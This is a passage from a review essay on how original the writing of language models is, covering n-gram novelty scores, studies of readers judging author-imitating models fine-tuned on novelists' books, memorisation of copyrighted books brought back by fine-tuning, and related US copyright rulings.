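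Changing the model itself had larger effects. Going from OLMo-1B to OLMo-7B raised quality from 0.614 to 0.766 on the stories and from 0.278 to 0.458 on the practical problems, but changed originality little. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* extends the comparison to a model with 32 billion weights and again finds that the gain comes mainly from quality. Replacing OLMo-7B with its successor of the same size, OLMo-2 7B, did raise originality.

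Post-training had its largest effect on poetry, where it more than doubled the novelty score. Some of this gain was to be expected, because the task's short instruction and short answer closely resemble what the model practised in post-training, and the checklist rewards following instructions. But originality also rose, from 0.413 to 0.705. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that the Creativity Index, an earlier measure based on n-grams, had shown originality falling after training on human preferences. They suggest that the results differ because the Creativity Index compares outputs with a large collection of internet text, while their own score uses only the text that the particular model trained on. In this first version of the paper, their evidence on post-training comes from a single pair of models.

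### How writers judge unusual wording

Any score built on n-grams treats unfamiliar wording as a sign of originality. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested this assumption with 26 professional writers, most of them recruited through creative writing programmes and a freelancing site. The study used 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker* and 50 passages that OLMo and OLMo-2 wrote from summaries of the same fiction. A program split each passage at its punctuation marks and highlighted about half of the resulting expressions. Three writers read each passage closely and judged whether each highlighted expression made sense by itself, fitted its context, and was unusual or otherwise original. An expression counted as creative in a writer's judgement if it met all three criteria.

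Together with a smaller follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, this produced 8,618 annotations. The researchers compared them with a measure of how predictable each expression was from the training data. For each word, the measure finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the data and looks up how often the word followed that run.

Writers were more likely to find an expression creative if its wording was unusual. An increase of one standard deviation in the measure of unusualness roughly doubled the odds. Yet writers judged the most unusual quarter of expressions not creative about 91 per cent of the time. A quarter of the expressions they found creative were less unusual than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only common words in common sequences. The writer who marked it as creative admired how it conveyed the narrator's emotional distance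 from his partner. GPT-5's phrase about a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" was among the most unusual, but a writer judged that it did not fit its context.

The 91 per cent figure is weaker evidence against n-grams than it seems, because the writers rated only 7 per cent of highlighted expressions as novel, so any method of picking expressions would yield mostly uncreative ones. An n-gram count is a weak signal, so it is unreliable for a single phrase but may still be useful for comparing averages over hundreds of texts, as Padmakumar and colleagues do.

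The study also found a more serious problem with that use. In the text from both OLMo models, the more unusual an expression was, the less likely it was to fit its context, whereas in the human fiction unusual expressions fitted as often as ordinary ones. So when originality rises in text from these models, some of the increase is probably awkward phrasing. The quality mark ought to correct for this, but model judges may be poor at detecting it. Saakyan and colleagues asked leading models to find the expressions that the writers had marked. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines hits and false alarms, GPT-5 scored about 41 for novel expressions and only about 14 for ill-fitting ones, where random guessing would score about 10 and 2. Its prompt included about 15 examples of each kind, but such examples did little to improve any model's score. GPT-4o's task in the OLMo experiment was easier,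 since it marked whole texts against a checklist, but it could still have missed many odd phrases.

The odds that the writers would find an expression creative were also about half as high for a model's as for a human author's. This held for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as well as the two OLMo models, although the two commercial models contributed only five passages each and their developers have since replaced both models.

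### Fixation on examples

Seeing examples can narrow people's ideas, an effect psychologists call fixation. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which product developers who first saw existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas. It argues that language models should behave similarly, because each new token depends on the text before it. If the first item in a list of fitness products is a device that tracks progress, later items are likely to involve tracking too. An example in the prompt should have the same effect.

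In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. One prompt included a single example, that a bottle can store and dispense yarn without tangling. An automatic scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5. The average was 3.48 with the example and 3.49 with the plain prompt. With the example, the number of ideas per response fell from 57.6 to 49.5, and it fell for every model except Grok 4.1.

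This is only weak evidence of fixation, because fewer ideas are not necessarily more similar. The comparison with other prompts is more informative. Telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet raised average originality to 3.89, and suggesting fields to think about, such as art and survival, raised it to 3.88. An ordinary example produced no comparable increase. The choice of example could matter a good deal, because the study tried only one, the yarn dispenser, which is a fairly tame idea.

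*Automating creativity*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 produced more and better ideas with examples than without, though the difference was not statistically significant. Together, the two results give little reason to expect examples to make ideas much better or much worse.

There is some direct evidence that models copy from the examples in their prompts. *BARE* (2025), a study of models that generate training data for other models, compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The base model's outputs were more varied in every domain except a coding task, where it repeated phrases from the examples in its prompt. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the same field, notes that few-shot prompts make outputs fit the task better but risk this kind of repetition. Both effects come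 from imitating the examples. A model that matches their format may also match their content, and a handful of examples often doesn't show which features the user wants to keep.

Other material in a prompt can push a model away from its usual answers. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that models keep returning to familiar solutions, and that adding surprising keywords to the prompt helps somewhat, but their outputs still resemble one another. *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses* (Wong, Goes and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. The researchers asked four open models for new uses of six household objects and supplied a short factual text with each request. When the text was about a randomly chosen subject, novelty ratings rose from 69 to 85 out of 100.

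Much of this novelty came from the text in the prompt, as the answers show. Given a paragraph about the virginal, an early keyboard instrument, a model suggested using a fork to pluck its strings. This is Boden's combinational creativity, but the prompt supplied one of the two ideas. Given a text saying that early forks had two tines and were for carving, the model proposed "carving meat". Answers based on facts about the object itself still averaged 81 for novelty. The same four models that wrote the answers also judged them. They rated each answer without seeing the text that inspired it, so their ratings could not account for how much of it came from that text.

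### Research ideas

Research ideas are a harder test of novelty than uses for a fork, because an idea can be unoriginal even when it shares no wording with its source. The best-known study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote an idea for a project, and others reviewed human and model ideas without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

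Each prompt contained six published papers, which the researchers had summarised by hand in the format they wanted for the ideas. Some prompts also included abstracts of related papers found by a search. Every prompt listed the titles of ideas the model had already produced, with an instruction not to repeat them. The model generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The repetition looks like fixation, but the study had no condition without examples, so it is unclear whether the six papers caused it. A ranking program, or in one condition a human expert, chose which of the remaining ideas went to the reviewers.

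Reviewers can rate an idea as novel because they don't know its source, which Franceschelli and Musolesi call novelty for the beholder. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that 50 model-written research proposals might have copied. Many of the proposals were generated with Si and colleagues' method. The experts found that 24 per cent of the proposals either paraphrased an earlier paper, with the method matching step by step, or borrowed heavily from one, without crediting it. Automatic plagiarism detectors did badly at catching these cases. An n-gram score would probably miss them too, since a paraphrase shares few long word runs with its original.

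Most of the proposals still have no identified source, but a new idea may not be worth much. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) examined this possibility in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned human and model ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the model's ideas, including for novelty, fell much further than scores for the human ideas. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on several measures.

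## A language model fine-tuned on one novelist's books

Five unusual examples in a prompt barely changed the novelty of a base model's stories. Fine-tuning can use far more material, up to everything an author has published. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) made an early attempt in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's writings and put ten philosophical questions to both the model and Dennett. Experts on his work saw his answer to each question beside four from the model. The experts picked his answer 51 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20 per cent, and on two questions they chose one of the model's answers more often than his. The model's answers may have sounded like Dennett because they paraphrased views he had often published.

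In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned a separate model on the books of each of 30 living literary authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Sally Rooney. They then had readers compare the models' prose with that of trained human writers.

### Turning summaries back into prose

The people and the models both had to write up to 450 words in the voice of a given author, following a summary of a real passage by that author. Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose 50 authors and prepare a prompt for each. Each prompt contained 20 excerpts from across the author's work, a description of the style, and the summary. For Ottessa Moshfegh, the summary described a narrator who buys a video recorder on 11 September 2001 and keeps rewatching a woman's leap from the North Tower.

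Nearly all of the 28 human writers came from American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual advanced degree in creative writing. They chose which authors to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total. For the prompting condition, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old.

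The researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of the 30 living authors. They bought the author's books in electronic form, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt. In each training pair, the input was an instruction to write about that content in the author's style, and the target output was the author's own text. This technique, called instruction back-translation, creates the instructions that novels lack. Because the input already supplies the events, the model can lower its loss mainly by getting better at predicting how the author tells them, including the word choice, the rhythm and the small details that a summary omits.

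The researchers kept the test passages out of the fine-tuning data. They took one passage from each fine-tuned model and paired it with each of the three human imitations of the same author, making 90 pairs.

The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 general readers with college degrees. None of the judges knew which passages came from a model. To judge quality, they read the two passages and chose the better written one. To judge style, they also read the author's original passage and chose the imitation that was closer to it.

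### How the experts' preference reversed

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a text that readers choose 75 per cent of the time has odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it divides the odds that readers choose the model's text by the odds that they choose the human's, so values above 1 favour the model. If *p* is the chance that a reader chooses the model's text, then

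odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

Squaring the odds makes preferences look larger than they are. At *p* = 0.75 the odds ratio is 9, although readers chose the model's text only three times as often as the human's. The table therefore also gives percentages, with the three prompted models averaged.

| Readers and question | Chose the prompted model | Odds ratio | Chose the fine-tuned model | Odds ratio |
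|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 27% | 0.13 | 58% | 1.87 |
| Experts, style | 29% | 0.16 | 74% | 8.16 |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 1.82 | 70% | 5.42 |
| General readers, style | 51% | 1.06 | 80% | 16.65 |

Experts preferred the human passages when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the models' passages after fine-tuning. The change is just as clear for GPT-4o, the only model in both conditions. When judging quality, experts chose its text 19 per cent of the time with prompting and 58 per cent after fine-tuning. For style, the figure rose from 32 to 74 per cent. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says he was most surprised by how much the outcome depended on how the researchers used the models.

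The experts' preference is strong on style but modest on quality. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 58 per cent figure runs from 52 to 64 per cent, but it accounts only for differences between readers, not between passages. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, and the experts largely agreed about which ones were good. Another 30 passages from the same models could therefore have produced a noticeably different result, possibly an equal split.

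The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is also uneven. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens of text as prompting. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward or illogical phrasing in the fine-tuned passages, and generated a new passage when one left out part of the summary or copied from the original. These steps probably helped the fine-tuned models somewhat. Prompting might do better with newer models. Even in this study, experts preferred prompted Claude's text to the human text on quality 43 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for each of the other two prompted models.

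General readers already liked the prompted models' prose, but they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the reasons these readers gave, which were mostly that a passage flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. The experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, specific images and whether the text explained too much.

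### Clichés, detectors and the size of the training set

Much of the improvement seems to come from the model losing its chatbot habits. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only one of the 30 fine-tuned passages (3 per cent) and none of the human ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91 per cent of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones.

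Chakrabarty and colleagues had a Claude model list the clichés in each passage, and two of the researchers independently removed phrases they did not consider clichés. Cliché density is the percentage of a passage's words that belong to phrases both researchers kept. Passages with a higher cliché density tended to get higher detector scores (a correlation of 0.60). Experts were less likely to choose prompted passages with high detector scores, and cliché density accounted for 16.4 per cent of that relationship. After fine-tuning, the share was 1.3 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

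This supports the idea that clichés put experts off, but they are only a small part of the explanation. Clichés and two other features of style together accounted for about a quarter of the relationship in the prompted passages. The figure for the fine-tuned passages means little, because nearly all of them had low detector scores and there was hardly any relationship left to explain.

The experts' comments are more informative about what changed. In one test passage, Tony Tulathimutte's character Kant comes out as gay by email and finds the mild replies disappointing. Prompted GPT-4o compared his subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to overcooked spaghetti. All three experts preferred a plainer human version. The fine-tuned model wrote in a profane, jokey voice full of internet slang, and all three preferred its version to the same human passage.

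This is evidence against Klinge and colleagues' claim that language models almost inevitably write kitsch. But the oddness of the prose is Tulathimutte's, and readers didn't think the model had captured it. When they judged style, they chose the model's version only 18 per cent of the time, the lowest figure for any author.

The amount of training text made no detectable difference to readers' preferences. It ranged from 0.89 million tokens for Tulathimutte, who had published two books, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. These differences explained less than 2 per cent of the variation between authors on either question. With a single passage per author, though, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

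If more text really doesn't help, fine-tuning may just move GPT-4o away from the polite, explanatory manner it acquired in post-training, instead of teaching it each author's voice in depth. Any literary fiction might then be enough. Fine-tuning a model on one author and asking it to imitate another would test this, but the study has no such condition. Some passages do suggest the models learned things specific to an author. The Junot Díaz model, for instance, mentioned "fukú", the curse in his novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*, in a scene from a different book. GPT-4o may have known the word already, but experts praised the passage for using Díaz's vocabulary.

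Fine-tuning costs less when there is less text, so imitating an author with few books is very cheap. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that training a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. At the study's rates, a human writer would charge about $25,000 for that many words. However, the model's text needs much more work to become a finished novel, and the researchers leave out the cost of directing and editing the model's output.

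### What was new in the passages

One of the study's scenes shows which parts of a passage the model had to invent. In a New Yorker essay, the novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara describes Chakrabarty's first test of the method. He fine-tuned GPT-4o on almost all of Han Kang's translated writings but left out a scene from *The White Book* in which the narrator's mother gives birth alone and the baby soon dies. In Han's text, the mother repeats "For God's sake don't die".

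In the published study, the fine-tuned model's version of this scene has the mother murmur "Live, please live. Go on living and become my son." She boils water in a rice bowl on a gas burner, and the baby is "as thin as a rat". None of these details is in Han's passage. Han's passage does contain the scissors, the white cloth, the mother's plea, the death and the cold floor, and most of these also appear in the human imitations, because everyone worked from the same summary. The model contributed the wording and some of the details, but it did not have to come up with the situation, the characters or the order of events.

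The summaries sometimes passed on other novelists' wording, not just Han's. The original of a speech from Colson Whitehead's *The Underground Railroad*, the fine-tuned model's version and one of the human versions all begin "Valentine Farm is a delusion". Another human version shares the phrase "murder, theft, and cruelty" with both the original and the model's version. The most likely explanation is that the summary contained these phrases, so they do not show that the model had memorised the speech.

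To check for copying, the researchers used ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, the longest sequence shared by "the baby was dead by morning" and "by morning the child was dead" is "the … was dead", which is three of the six words in each sentence, so the score is 0.5. Identical texts score 1. The models' passages scored low against the originals, between 0.16 and 0.23. Most of that score could come from common words, since any two passages about the same event will share many of them in the same order.

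Like an n-gram score, ROUGE-L misses borrowed ideas that are reworded, and it can miss a short copied phrase in a long text. The researchers compared each passage only with the original version of the same scene, which they had kept out of the fine-tuning data, but a model that copied would be more likely to copy from the books it had trained on.

The study also counts the words in each passage from a fine-tuned model that belong to phrases found anywhere in the author's books. Their share of the passage ranged from zero for five authors, including George Saunders, to 10.2 per cent for Kazuo Ishiguro, whose model produced four such phrases totalling 20 words. Han Kang's model produced one phrase of five words. Whitehead's produced two phrases totalling 30 words, though some of those may have come through the summary. The figures would probably have been somewhat higher if the researchers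 had not regenerated passages that copied from the originals. Fine-tuned models can also reproduce long stretches of books when a prompt is suited to drawing them out, but these passages were clearly not assembled from the author's sentences.

The readers' choices are weaker evidence of originality, because readers were asked which passage was better written and which was closer to the author, but not which was more original. A high score for style means that the model reproduced an existing style well. In Boden's terms, the passages are at most exploratory, since they apply an established style to a situation that someone else supplied. The Dennett model had a harder task in one respect, because it received only a question and had to supply the content of its answer.

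The human competitors were also imitating someone else, under the same constraints. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that MFA writers may not be especially good mimics and that payment may not bring out their best work. They didn't include the original authors' passages in the comparison because readers might have recognised them or found them online. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, a summary of a conversation with Vara, describes creative writing students as preferring the imitations to "the writers themselves", or being unable to tell the difference. The published experiment doesn't support this, because it compared the model's imitations only with other people's imitations. It leaves open whether a fine-tuned model can write as well as Han Kang or produce anything as good as what she would write next.

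Chakrabarty and colleagues cite two outside results to support their own. One is from Vara's essay, in which, they report, even accomplished novelists had trouble telling fine-tuned imitations from human writing. The other is a *New York Times* quiz in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The quiz adds little to the case for fine-tuning, since general readers in the main experiment liked prompted text about as much. Vara's report is more relevant, but novelists who can't tell an imitation from human writing don't necessarily find it original.

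### The writers' reactions

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers after telling them which passages came from a model. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred a model's passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred a model's passage to a colleague's. Because the model's passage had been preferred in every pair, the writers were probably gloomier than they would have been after seeing a balanced sample.

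Many of the writers were shaken. One said the results had caused "doubts about my own grasp over language", and another wondered what in their own writing a model could not mimic. A third had not expected a model to understand irony. Several responded that writing is valuable for the process, as a way of thinking or making sense of experience, which is close to Ted Chiang's view of art.

Other comments bear more directly on what the experiment measured. One writer admitted judging mainly by readability, and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. If other judges did the same, the quality scores may have penalised originality in both kinds of text. Another thought that the models tend to make writing alike, just as American MFA programmes do. On that view, the human passages were themselves fairly conventional, and beating them is less impressive. A third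 said that creative writing recombines old tropes but also needs some insight that produces something completely new. Anyone would find it hard to show such insight in 450 words based on someone else's plot.

### Training on whole books

A novelist has to invent situations and sustain them, so longer texts would be a better test. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) extend the summary method to entire books. They work for Pageshift Entertainment, which develops the model they describe. They train it on about 6,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, so it learns from many authors rather than one.

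Other models first summarise each book scene by scene, then combine the results into chapter summaries and finally into a plan of the whole book, with story arcs, character profiles and notes on style. They also write a request that a user might have made for such a book. Given the request, the fine-tuned model learns to produce the overall plan first, then the chapter plans, and finally the original text. Plans make up 39 per cent of the training tokens and the books 60 per cent.

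The researchers started from Ministral 3 14B, a base model with 14 billion weights. They avoided an assistant model because post-training teaches assistants to be direct and truthful, while fiction often needs characters who lie and narrators who withhold information. The detector and cliché results suggest the same problem with GPT-4o's post-training.

The test used 360 requests for original stories and fan fiction, many in modern genres far from the model's training books. Language models extracted information from each resulting first chapter, and fixed rules were used to determine whether the chapter passed each of seven tests drawn from narrative theory. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. It left an important mystery open at the end of 32.2 per cent of its chapters, compared with less than 8 per cent for either rival. Claude did better at keeping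 a character's goal active, making the opening situation clear and controlling the point of view.

These results are promising for first chapters, but the model had trouble following its own plans. An automatic score for how well each chapter matched its plan fell from 73 per cent for the first chapter to 51 per cent for the last one tested. The model also lost details before it began writing the prose. The match between the book's short preview and its full plan scored only 54 per cent for original fiction and 28 per cent for fan fiction. Zierstek and colleagues consider the model's adherence to its chapter plans too weak for reliable book-length writing.

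The seven tests measure craft, and a chapter with a very familiar story could pass them all. They also don't compare the generated chapters with the training books. That comparison would be particularly useful because Zierstek and colleagues deliberately kept training until the model's continuations were highly predictable, which raises the risk of memorisation.

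## Memorised books that resurface after fine-tuning

The fine-tuned imitations in the reader study shared few phrases with the authors' books, but checking one passage per author can miss text that a model has stored and only occasionally produces. A model has memorised a passage if some prompt makes it reproduce the wording exactly or almost exactly. Researchers first showed memorisation in language models by supplying the opening words of a passage and letting the model continue. Later work found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise a text when their training data contains more copies of it.

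In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into prose, much as the reader study did (two of the researchers worked on both). They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, without any opening words from the text. For some famous books, the models produced hundreds of consecutive words of the original.

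### How much of each book came back

The study covers 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors and three models that are no longer current, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. For 30 of the books, the researchers fine-tuned each model on other works by the same author. For the other 51, they fine-tuned it only on books by Haruki Murakami. The model then wrote 100 versions of every passage in a test book from a detailed summary of that passage.

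The main measure is book coverage, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced at least once as part of a matching run of five or more words. A program compares every version with the whole book, marks the matching runs, discards phrases that were already in the prompt, and pools what remains. Suppose one version matches words 1 to 6 of a 20-word passage and another matches words 5 to 12. Together they cover 12 words, or 60 per cent, although neither contains more than eight of them in a row.

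Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 7.4 per cent of the average book and never copied more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35 per cent on books by the author they had trained on. When trained on Murakami, they averaged 49 per cent on other authors' books, probably because that group includes bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Individual books gave very different kinds of result, and the table shows a few examples from GPT-4o after training on Murakami.

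| Book | Coverage | Longest run in one output | Separate runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* (Neil Gaiman) | 92% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* (Margaret Atwood) | 72% | 425 words | 551 |
| *Between the World and Me* (Ta-Nehisi Coates) | 54% | 354 words | 106 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* (Ali Hazelwood) | 43% | 17 words | 0 |
| *The Water Dancer* (Ta-Nehisi Coates) | 33% | 23 words | 1 |
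| *Human Acts* (Han Kang) | 25% | 15 words | 0 |
| *Midnight's Children* (Salman Rushdie) | 23% | 103 words | 36 |

Coverage is a poor guide to serious copying. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Love Hypothesis* was almost twice its coverage of *Midnight's Children*, yet it copied long runs only from Rushdie's book. In the tests with Murakami-trained models, 77 per cent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, which can be ordinary English such as "at the end of the day". Only 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 words or more, or very roughly 3 per cent of the average book. But *Coraline* is a clear case of memorisation, because these long runs made up 69 per cent of the book, compared with 44 per cent for both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

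Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books covered 0.9 per cent of each other on average. When the researchers compared a book with a fine-tuned model's versions of an unrelated book, coverage averaged 11.1 per cent. GPT-4o's coverage before fine-tuning was lower, at 7.4 per cent, even though it was writing from summaries of the right book. Fine-tuned models apparently share more stock phrases with novels in general, so part of the rise from 7.4 per cent does not come from memorisation. The researchers report their results as multiples of coverage before fine-tuning, up to 15 times, which makes the effect look larger than it is.

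Even 11.1 per cent may underestimate the overlap expected by chance, because two independent accounts of the same scene will share names, objects and actions. For a book like *Human Acts*, with no matching run longer than 15 words, it is hard to tell whether the model had memorised anything. Runs of several hundred words do indicate memorisation, because they essentially never occur by chance.

Memorised and new text can also occur in the same output. In one test passage, from Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's *Americanah*, the heroine, Ifemelu, argues with a Haitian poet at a dinner party about whether race matters in love. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on Adichie's other books, invented most of the conversation and gave the poet a white husband who isn't in the original scene. When Ifemelu began to speak, the model reproduced about 200 words of her speech from the novel, then departed from the original again.

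### Where the text was stored

A model fine-tuned on Murakami's books could not have learned sentences from Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* during fine-tuning. The summaries can't account for copied runs of 400 words either. Liu and colleagues checked whether the models copied more when a summary was closer to the original passage, and found almost no relationship (every correlation was within 0.09 of zero). The only plausible source is the models' earlier training.

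Coverage hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, so the effect was not specific to Murakami. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, brought back about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as training on Murakami had. But training on machine-written stories raised coverage of Atwood's novel only slightly, and the models produced almost no long runs.

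The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reconnects a model with text it stored in pretraining when the fine-tuning text was also in the pretraining data. The evidence that models store the text is very strong, but the evidence about when fine-tuning brings it back is weaker. Woolf's novels differ from the machine-written stories in other ways besides being in the pretraining data. The stories came from a collection called SimpleStories and carried the name of an invented author, so training on them may never have moved the models towards literary prose. Recent novels that the models had not seen would make a better comparison. *The Handmaid's Tale* was also the only test book for both Woolf and the machine-written stories.

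Llama 3.1 405B provides more direct evidence because Meta released both the base model and the post-trained version. The base model covered up to 92 per cent of a test book, with copied stretches of up to 2,680 words. The post-trained version covered between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, the lower end of which is no more than would be expected by chance. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised coverage to between 50 and 80 per cent. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning text was all in English. Post-training had therefore left the books in the model's weights but made the model much less likely to produce them.

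These results also bear on whether the reader study could have used any literary fiction for fine-tuning. Almost any seems to be enough to make a model recall memorised books, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning on Murakami would also make a model's imitation of Atwood more convincing.

How the books got into the pretraining data is less certain. The three models reproduced very similar parts of the same books, which suggests that their developers used much the same sources. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest copied runs. When the search ignored capital letters and differences in punctuation, only about 13 per cent of the runs over 150 words were missing, so web pages could have supplied much of the text. An exact search left about 90 per cent missing, which on its own would have pointed to complete copies of the books. Such copies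 were available, since 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections, and a developer could easily have used both kinds of source.

### Why most imitations still share little with their sources

A model can reproduce most of *Coraline*, yet Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the fine-tuned prose in the reader study as "non-verbatim". Much of the difference comes from the number of samples. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of reproducing a certain sentence each time it writes a scene, someone who reads one version will probably not see the sentence, but the chance that it appears at least once in 100 versions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. The reader study used only one passage per author, after the researchers had screened for copying.

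The two studies also use different denominators. The reader study measured the share of an output that came from the author's books, while coverage is the share of a book that appears anywhere in a huge amount of output. Generating 100 versions of every passage in a 90,000-word novel produces about nine million words. Liu and colleagues don't report how much of that text is copied, and for a typical book nearly all of it could be new wording.

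Across the 81 books, coverage also rose with the number of ratings on the website Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70), presumably because people quote and copy popular books more often online. Most of the authors in the reader study write literary fiction with a smaller audience than *Twilight*. For authors who appear in both studies, the results agree fairly well. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro borrowed the largest share of its wording, and his *Never Let Me Go* had the highest coverage in the same-author tests, at 61 per cent for GPT-4o, with one run of 225 words. The imitation of Han Kang borrowed almost nothing, and GPT-4o produced no long runs from *Human Acts*. With one passage per author, this agreement could be partly luck.

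Rare copied passages are still a problem for someone who wants original text, because they can come from unexpected places. Among GPT-4o's copied runs of more than 20 words, 40 per cent came from a different part of the book than the passage summarised, often from one on a similar subject. Summaries of 23 different passages in *Midnight's Children* all led models to reproduce text from the same passage. A novelist who asks a fine-tuned model for a new scene could unknowingly receive somebody's published sentences, and the reader study's ROUGE-L check would not find them. Searching all the books by the author used for fine-tuning would find sentences copied from that author, but a model trained on Murakami might reproduce sentences by Atwood.

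### What copyright law counts as copying

Copyright protects a work's expression, roughly its particular words and their arrangement, but not its ideas, facts or style. A new scene in Han Kang's style doesn't infringe her copyright just because readers recognise the style, but DeepSeek's output of 406 consecutive words from Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* is plainly copying. Runs of five to nine common words usually have little legal importance, so the same few long passages matter most both in law and in a sensible reading of the coverage figures.

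In the United States, copying without permission is lawful if it is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or character, is more likely to qualify. Two district court decisions in June 2025 applied these factors to training on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. Anthropic later settled with the authors. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's training highly transformative and ruled for the company on a record with no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

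Neither set of authors had shown that the models' outputs reproduced their books. Liu and colleagues argue that such evidence could change the result, because a model that readily supplies a book's text could replace sales of the book. They point to Google Books, where judges accepted the scanning of whole books partly because Google's security kept users from reading more than snippets. The US Copyright Office similarly said in a May 2025 report on AI that the amount a developer copies may count less against fair use if the developer effectively limits the protected text a model can output. Fine-tuning evidently gets past some of those limits, although Google's output filter still blocked many of Gemini's responses.

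Law professor Matthew Sag would give such experiments less weight. His brief in the current litigation against OpenAI, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), argues that courts should judge outputs under realistic conditions. Hardly anyone would fine-tune a model and sample every passage 100 times to avoid buying *The Hunger Games*. But expanding summaries into fiction is a realistic use of a writing tool, and accidental copying during that work would be harder to dismiss. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the authors in the same litigation, argues that training isn't transformative and harms an existing market for licences.

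Under the theory of "market dilution", which the Copyright Office discussed in its report, AI output can damage an author's market by flooding it with works of the same kind, even if it copies no sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their readers' preference for fine-tuned imitations as evidence of this kind of effect. Sag's brief calls the harms speculative and collective, and a poor fit for individual rights. Liu and colleagues write that the courts in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rejected the theory, but the decisive factor in *Kadrey* was the plaintiffs' lack of evidence, so a better-prepared case might still succeed. In September 2026, Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the theory as unsettled.

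### Recent rulings, and whether a model is itself a copy

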